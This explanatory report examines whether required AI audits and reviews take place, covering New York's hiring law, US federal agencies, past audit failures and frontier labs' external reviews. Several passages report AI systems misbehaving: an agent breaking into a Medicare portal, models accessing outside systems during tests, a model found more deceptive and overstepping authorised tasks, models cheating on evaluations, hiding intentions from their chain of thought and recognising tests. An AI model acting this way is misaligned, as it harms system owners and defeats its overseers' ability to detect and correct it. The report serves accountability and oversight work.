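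Because NIST gives competing algorithms the same task, a developer can't blame a poor result on a different population or definition, as Epic and Flock could. Few auditors could match the programme's scale. For a study of differences between demographic groups, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images. A similar programme for sepsis models would need hospitals to agree on one definition of sepsis and share records from many kinds of patient.

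Developers still decide whether to take part and which version to submit. A buyer also can't tell from a rank whether an algorithm is accurate enough. An algorithm could climb 100 places and still make too many mistakes for a police force, while one in 178th place might be good enough to unlock an office door. NIST tests algorithms rather than installations. A plate reader could do well in a central test and still fail in Roseville, where the cameras were too high and too far from the cars. The deployer would therefore need a local test as well.

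## Whether required reviews take place

A rule that requires a review or a local test doesn't guarantee that anyone carries one out. New York City's hiring law is a good case to examine because employers must publicly post a summary of each yearly bias audit. Since the law took effect in July 2023, researchers have counted the posted audits, and state auditors have examined how well the city enforces the law.

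### Counting audits in New York City

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its profiles on LinkedIn and the job site Indeed. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited employers to correct any errors.

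Researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about an automated tool. Some of the employers had no vacancies in the city at the time. Of the 267 with vacancies there, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The search probably missed a few audits and notices. The researchers learned of two of the audits only when employers answered their emails. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send directly to applicants. Most of the sample came from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and retailers and warehouses that hire few graduates might behave differently.

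### Why a missing audit may not be a breach

The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Suppose two employers buy the same product to score job applications, and their applicants see the same online form. The employer that bases 60% of its decision on the score needs an audit, but the one that gives the score and the interview equal weight doesn't.

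Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance", meaning an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided the law doesn't apply. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it prefers not to publish. It may have posted the documents somewhere obscure, or sent its notices by email.

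The 14 audits among 267 employers are therefore compatible with almost any rate of compliance. If the law covered 60% of those employers, about 9% of the covered ones had posted an audit. If it covered 20%, about 26% had, and if it covered only the 14 that posted audits, all the covered employers had complied.

The employers' answers to the researchers' emails are inconclusive, because nobody checked them and most employers in the study gave none. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

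Canadian federal departments must publish a review or summary for every system at impact level 2 or above, so a missing document would be harder to explain there.

### Why the published results look so good

Audits under the New York law report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Wright and colleagues found 386 ratios in the published audits, and only nine were below 0.8.

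The tools may be that fair, or employers may be withholding bad results. Auditors who spoke to researchers for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These are the auditors' recollections, but the researchers saw one case that fits. An employer had removed its report before the count began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer didn't reply to questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

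An employer with a poor audit result has a financial reason not to publish it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If the chance of paying that much is 1%, the expected fine is $5,475 a year. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published audit as evidence in a discrimination case, which can cost the employer far more.

The audits also leave out many of the smallest groups. City rules let auditors exclude a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because the results would be unreliable. Employers omitted 20% of the ratios under this rule, mostly those for indigenous people.

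### The state's audit of the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the hiring law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective".

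The state auditors interviewed staff at three city bodies, read their procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and repeated some of DCWP's own checks, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells help with bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but the law firm's account agrees with theirs on the main findings.

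Seventy-five percent of the test calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The Comptroller's staff repeated DCWP's checks of 32 companies that had published audits. DCWP had found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results.

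This in effect rechecked the enforcer's work, and the gap is large. But the 17 potential problems may involve fewer than 17 companies, since one company can have several, and a full investigation might find that some were not breaches. The sample also came from lists of employers already known to have published an audit, so it can't show how many others should have published one and didn't, and those employers may well be the worse offenders.

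The two reviews probably differed partly because DCWP didn't use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. The job was also unfamiliar to the department, whose commissioner at the time told the city council in June 2025 that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that the department had not received many complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls are misrouted and applicants rarely know how much weight a tool's score carried.

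DCWP told the Comptroller it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. Citing a lack of resources, it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

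Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tries it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could answer the question that the students couldn't by asking a random sample of employers how they use their tools.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm describes pricing, subscriptions and AI as areas of close scrutiny and advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. The Comptroller's findings may therefore be a poor guide to enforcement in 2027.

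The city has a similar problem with its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), which covers a separate audit by the Comptroller, reports that the city relies on its agencies to say which tools they use. The city replied that its latest yearly list contained a record number of tools. That is progress, but the list still includes only the tools that agencies chose to report.

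### US federal agencies after the April 2026 deadline

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact AI, including an independent review, or stop using the AI. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. In several cases, reporters could compare an agency's answer with its published inventory of AI systems.

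| Agency | What it told reporters | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | No active system breaks the rules | One high-impact system, which removes personal details from text |
| Veterans Affairs | It has complied | Entries on safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact systems; four others withdrawn from use or retired |
| NASA | Its one high-impact system has the proper guardrails | Independent review not completed; monitoring plans unfinished |
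| State | It decommissioned no AI systems | One high-impact system retired; no established appeal process listed for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | It is still confirming the status of its systems | One system no longer labelled high-impact; the one still in use doesn't meet every requirement |
| Energy | No reply | Two systems no longer labelled high-impact |

NASA's spokesperson and its inventory contradict each other, unless the agency doesn't count independent review among the proper guardrails. Even the inventories are self-reported, and an entry marking a review as complete doesn't show who did it or what they found.

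The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation neither answered nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security's high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph people and identify them from a database. The department had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had a year's notice of the deadline, and the previous administration had set similar requirements in March 2024.

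*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a private site from AI Analytics that standardises the agencies' entries, gives a wider count of 445 high-impact systems.

| Independent review | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 37 | 8% |
| In progress | 90 | 20% |
| Not stated | 318 | 71% |

An agency may have left an entry blank because it reviewed the system without recording it, or because it hasn't deployed the system yet, in which case the deadline doesn't apply. If every blank stood for a finished review, the true share would be 80%. The figures for testing before launch and for continuous monitoring are almost the same, with 318 blanks each, so agencies seem to have left whole sections of the form empty rather than skipped the independent review in particular.

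Earlier inventories were also incomplete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found missing or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined for 2022. Agencies have since had more to list, reporting 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

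### Waivers and changes of label

Agencies have rarely formally waived an independent review. FedScoop found that most inventories don't mention waivers. The Energy Department waived the review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the tool didn't need a waiver because the department had classified it as not high-impact.

An agency can avoid the same work, without having to justify a waiver, by changing a system's label. The Energy Department's two relabelled systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at another laboratory. The new labels could easily be correct, since an office assistant may not be the main basis for any decision about people's rights. But an outsider who sees only the new label can't tell whether the agency was correcting a mistake or avoiding the work.

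One label did get an outside check, at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which had identified no high-impact AI in its inventory. In September 2026 the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with statutory independence, reported on a pilot model for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed the pilot met the definition of high-impact use, but SBA managers disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency also had no process for identifying high-impact systems and had left the pilot off its inventory.

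Like the benefits agency's fraud model, the pilot could lead to an investigation of a person or business with an honest claim. The managers may have reasoned that a flag is only a lead for investigators and that a person makes the decision, but that argument would exempt most fraud models. SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact systems.

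Central government guidance can also narrow what counts as high-impact AI. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, said that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A private employer in New York City might need a yearly outside audit for a similar tool if the tool's score counted for more than any other factor.

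### British security agencies and police

Public inventories contain little about secret systems, so researchers have to rely more on what officials tell them. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on official guidance, other public documents, and 15 interviews with government representatives and companies conducted between August and October 2025.

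National security organisations mostly review their AI themselves and use outside tools for a few specialised tests. They adopted AI early, when few outside firms could review it, and built up their own experts. One interviewee said that assurance in the sector was "generally done well", but this is an insider's opinion of work that outsiders can't inspect. The evidence that a review procedure exists is better, because the intelligence agency GCHQ has published the code of Bailo, its system for keeping records of AI models. Bailo supports a technical review and a policy review of each model's record, but outsiders can't tell from the public code how critical the reviewers are.

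Interviewees were harsher about defence, describing assurance there as "nascent" and "not mature". Several called outside help "critical" because the armed forces lack the staff and skills to do everything themselves. One said that colleagues value stopping to think about a problem less than "running toward delivery". These admissions are more persuasive than praise would be because the speakers had little to gain from them. However, the interviewees also included companies that sell assurance.

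The police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. But police interviewees worried about depending on the same few suppliers, because sensitive work tends to go to companies that have already passed security vetting.

### Hospitals that test their own models

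Hospitals decide for themselves whether to repeat a vendor's tests on local patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records.

Among hospitals that used such models, 61% said they had tested them for accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% said they had tested them for bias. At least 17% therefore tested for accuracy but not bias. A model that is accurate overall can still work badly for a small group, as the benefits agency's fraud model did for honest disabled claimants.

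Hospitals were more likely to report local testing if they developed their own models, had higher operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. A small independent hospital that buys its models is therefore less likely to test them, even though it may differ most from the places where the vendor tested them. It may also lack the statisticians and money for testing, which a testing requirement alone would not provide.

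The survey relies on hospitals' own reports, and "tested" can cover very different amounts of work. A hospital could truthfully answer yes after scoring a sepsis model only by patient, a method that at Tufts Medicine gave a far better result than scoring each prediction. The survey is also three years old, and more hospitals may test their models now.

### Audits in the research literature

Published research describes many audit designs but far fewer audits in use. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews research on audits that examine how an AI system's parts work with each other and with their surroundings. For example, if the benefits agency changed its booking software and the fraud model began to misread appointment records, an audit of the model alone could miss the fault.

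Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. They classified 38 (65.5%) as proposals or concepts rather than applications of an existing method, though their discussion gives the share as "over 66%". Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor. More than half of the documents didn't clearly identify the auditor, and the system's own developers took part in 47%. Davis and colleagues conclude that the auditor often "effectively becomes the auditee". They suggest this is partly because developers already have the data and the model, while outsiders have to ask for them.

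They also state that nearly 75% of the audits used an internal approach. This figure warrants some caution because it closely matches the 74% of documents that don't describe a role for outside vendors, and an audit without vendors can still have an independent auditor.

The review measures what researchers write about, which can differ from what organisations do. Consultancies rarely publish the audits they sell, and the search ended before several of the current rules existed. The review also left out audits of models alone, which may be more independent. Still, a benefits agency looking for a tested way to have an outsider lead an audit of its whole system would have found few examples.

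## Cases where internal review failed and where it worked

An organisation can carry out every required review and still miss a serious fault, or find the fault and go ahead anyway. Official inquiries into disasters show how this happens, because investigators can obtain emails and test records that outsiders rarely see. They don't show how often it happens, because no one holds an inquiry when nothing goes wrong. Frontier developers have also begun to publish incident reports and outside reviews of their risk assessments, although they largely choose what to release.

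### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Before each crash, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high. Software called MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. The US House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months and blamed Boeing's engineers and managers, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to its *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but other official inquiries found many of the same problems.

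Boeing's engineers assessed the aircraft's risks, and the FAA was responsible for reviewing their work. Good Morning America reports that the FAA delegated part of this review to Boeing under a programme that Congress created. Some Boeing employees checked designs as the FAA's "authorized representatives" while Boeing paid their salaries. They had an insider's access, and in principle they owed the FAA an honest account of what they found.

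At least one representative noticed part of the fatal fault and in 2016 raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not relay them to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. Boeing did not change the design adequately, and the committee called this failure one of the "core contributing factors". In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, while federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not report the result to the FAA.

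The FAA's own engineers could have asked about MCAS, but Boeing gave them little reason to. It did not classify the software as safety-critical. According to Good Morning America's report on the committee's findings, Boeing played down the fact that MCAS was a new system to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, letting it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The US transport department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about this change but key certification engineers did not. Like the benefits agency's choice of risk tier, Boeing's classification helped determine how closely others would examine the system.

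Pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect the production schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In a 2016 internal survey of the representatives doing the FAA's work, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, told Congress that the certification system was "not broken" but could improve. Delegation was decades old, and the aircraft it had helped to certify were mostly very safe. The FAA would also have needed many more specialists to do all the work itself. But the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, pointed out that the 737 MAX was "compliant and not safe". A more independent reviewer who only checked Boeing's paperwork against the rules might have approved it too.

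Congress reformed the system in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA approves each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees' work risk a civil penalty. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still retaliate through the employees' salaries and layoff rankings.

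The FAA had stopped Boeing's staff from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, but in September 2025 it began sharing the task with them in alternate weeks. The FAA can now compare how many faults each group finds. If its own inspectors regularly find more, either the aircraft differ or Boeing's staff are less strict.

### JPMorgan's risk model

At JPMorgan Chase, reviewers saw serious flaws in a new risk model but approved it anyway. The bank's Chief Investment Office had made very large bets on whether companies would repay their debts. The bank limited such bets using value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. In January 2012, the bets pushed the whole bank above its $125 million limit for four days in a row, according to a US Senate subcommittee's report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Managers temporarily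 raised the limit to $140 million while they waited for the new model, which would produce a lower figure.

An analyst in the same office built the new model. According to the bank's own task force, which also reported in 2013, he had never built a value-at-risk model before and did not get the support he asked for. People on the trading side, who thought the old model overstated the risk, had asked him to build it. The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the traders, then had to approve it. Staff in the investment office pressed the group to work quickly.

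The reviewers had good access. They knew that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and they described the process as "error prone". They also knew that the office had done little back-testing. They approved the model at the end of January on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but the office never finished the work and the reviewers did not make sure that it did.

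One of the spreadsheets contained a simple mistake in how it measured changes in rates. The analyst meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, it would give 0.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 9%, instead of 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 18%. Because the sum is twice the average, every change looked half as large as it was, which made the portfolio look safer.

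The new model cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, although the bets had not become safer. An obvious check would have been to run both models on past data and ask why they disagreed, but the Model Review Group thought this unnecessary because the new model was more sophisticated. The benefits agency's team similarly lowered its fairness risk score from 16 to 12 without altering the model, but JPMorgan's reviewers had a much larger drop to explain.

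In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion on the bets, and regulators fined it about $920 million. The approved model was only one cause of the losses. Managers also mostly ignored other warnings, including more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits between January and April. The Senate subcommittee also criticised the OCC, the bank's supervisor, for failing to question the new model.

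This happened less than a year after the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to subject their models to effective challenge. JPMorgan's independent review group had access to the model, but it accepted a promise to fix the flaws later from an office that wanted a lower risk estimate immediately. A reviewer who approves a system on condition that it is repaired needs the power to withdraw approval if the repairs aren't finished by the deadline.

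### When OpenAI's tests stopped a release

Internal review can also stop a product that a company wants to sell. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

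OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself. This self-assessment led the company to give up a planned launch in a competitive market, although it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It now requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before the public can.

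The decision came at a time of unusual scrutiny. In August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A few days before the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, the public learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. It is hard to know whether the same test results would have stopped a launch under less scrutiny, and outsiders can't tell whether earlier models would have failed the same tests.

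### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent in the Australian case was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

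Documents that the government later gave to parliament make it possible to see where the time went.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's staff read the email |
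| 15 September | 88 | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and other senior bodies have been told |

Critics focused on the delay in disclosure. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). But OpenAI itself may not have known about the breach for more than half of the 92 days. Its staff discovered it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so nobody had been watching closely enough to stop the agent at the time.

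After learning of the incident, OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). During those 29 days, Services Australia was running a portal with a flaw it didn't know about. OpenAI then sent the warning to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and took about 36 hours to read the email.

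A legal deadline might have shortened the middle part of the delay. If the EU's 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. Under Illinois's 72-hour limit, the deadline would have been 15 August. But neither rule was clearly designed for such a case, and an agent breaking into a website and reading some files may not meet Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident.

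In this case OpenAI ran the agent, assessed the incident and decided when to tell Services Australia. The agency could not review OpenAI's judgement until OpenAI contacted it. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the agent may also have affected three other government systems, whose owners depended on OpenAI in the same way.

### What Anthropic found while preparing for a reviewer

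Anthropic, another frontier developer, had similar incidents and discovered one of them partly because an outsider was about to look. Its Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to it.

In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and disclosed three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

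Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, although Claude was in effect checking earlier versions of itself and may share their blind spots.

Anthropic's staff found the gap themselves, because assembling evidence for METR made them check what they had. A count of the reviewer's own findings would not include this benefit of outside review.

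### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's published risk assessments. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not negligible. Two other Anthropic employees also reviewed the report.

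| METR's review | What METR could see | Did it agree that risk was low? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, written and spoken answers from staff | Yes | A model might pursue bad goals without writing down its reasoning |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Yes | The model may recognise tests, and Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of its abilities |
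| May 2026, automated research | Internal review, some monitoring results, details of a staff survey | Yes, but because of other evidence | Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion |
| November 2026, automated research | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Yes | The models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

In the first review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and a clean chain of thought then becomes weak evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might have been more than negligible, and revised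 parts of its report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

The first answer was probably an honest mistake, and nothing published suggests otherwise. But a reader of Anthropic's original report could not have detected it, and a reviewer who accepted the completed checklist would have missed it too. METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with those of employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one such employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistency.

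METR's second review examined a survey that Anthropic had used to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher. According to Anthropic's report, none of the 16 employees surveyed thought that improvements to the model's tools could make this possible within three months. Three had originally called it likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

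Anthropic's follow-up may have cleared up a misunderstanding about the question. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) warns that it might have put pressure on the five, and Anthropic's description was too brief to show whether it did. After the follow-up, the published result went from five out of 16 to none without any new test of the model. It would have been fairer to also follow up with some of the 11 who said no, since they could have misunderstood too.

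In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous version, Opus 4.5. METR cautions that it did not test the two models in exactly the same way. It also learned privately that one of Anthropic's experiments on covert behaviour had methodological problems. These probably made the model look more capable than it was, which is slightly reassuring about the model but less reassuring about Anthropic's other experiments.

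The third review agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticized the evidence for it. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report relied on a small and imprecise staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

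Reviewers of other AI systems could make the same distinction. Even if the benefits agency's model turned out to be fair, the project team's 40% figure would be a bad reason to believe it was. If a reviewer reported only "agree", the team could use the same reasoning for its next model, when the conclusion might be false.

### Whether METR's reviews changed anything

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four reviews in the table. This could be a sign of leniency or of low risks, so the ratings of individual claims are more informative. In the first review, METR rated 16 of Anthropic's claims and found notable problems with the reasoning behind three. In the second, it found significant problems with seven out of 15. It was uncertain about one of these, the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

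Anthropic also changed its reports in response. An earlier draft of METR's first review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed three and nine. For the second, METR (2026) published its reviews of both the February draft and the March revision, dropping two significant and six minor issues after the revision.

These numbers mainly measure improvements to documents. Both of the significant issues that METR dropped in March concerned gaps in Anthropic's argument, which staff could fix by rewriting it. METR's recommendations for reducing the risk itself required more work. For example, it suggested that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its employees' sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, instead of 10%. Readers would need to know whether recommendations like this one were carried out to judge whether a review has made a system safer.

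The early reviews also came too late to stop a release. By the time METR finished its second one, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without those weeks of use, which had passed without a major incident. But during that time the public was exposed to whatever risk the model posed.

METR did assess a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release, but had less to work with. It had ten business days of access and ran a few tests. Otherwise it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). A review this fast is closer to checking the company's reasoning than to testing its model.

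### Who controlled what METR could publish

METR carried out the Mythos 5.1 evaluation under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose by criticising Anthropic. But it could lose access to Anthropic's models and staff, which it needs to do this work. In the earlier calculation of what a reviewer loses by reporting a fault, access could replace future profits.

Anthropic also had varying degrees of control over the text. It checked the first review for confidential information and made no changes. It could veto publication of the second, but METR reports that the only redaction was to reword one minor issue. Anthropic could edit the summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation. It could also veto a short review of one part of its August 2026 risk report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic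 removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

A veto can matter even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften a sentence to avoid a dispute, and readers would have no way of knowing. METR's disclosures help, but they can only cover changes that someone knew they were making.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions but can still require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own, and says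 evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

The first results appeared in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters because a threshold set in advance is useful only if the company admits when a model has reached it.

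Readers can't fully judge who was right because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Still, readers of the report had to trust METR more, because its deeper access meant the reviewers had seen more that they couldn't repeat.

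In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this trust is premature. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so two competent reviewers could disagree about the same private evidence. Publishing more of that evidence would let other researchers test the reasoning and develop better methods, although some of it might help competitors or criminals.

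In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR has published unwelcome findings, such as the miscounted survey and the possible crossing of the threshold, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it. The ties could still affect which questions its staff think to ask.

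OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access for outside evaluators, and in November the company signed agreements with four organisations, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI could offer less because no law required it to give evaluators access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges notes that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it chooses, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

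## Who selects, pays and inspects outside auditors

An outside auditor may be careless, unqualified or anxious to keep a client. Most deployers can hire a different auditor next year, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. If the benefits agency pays a firm to audit its fraud model and the firm reports that the model is fair, claimants who have never dealt with the firm need some reason to believe it. Lawmakers are drawing on older kinds of auditing to address this problem.

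| Tool | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
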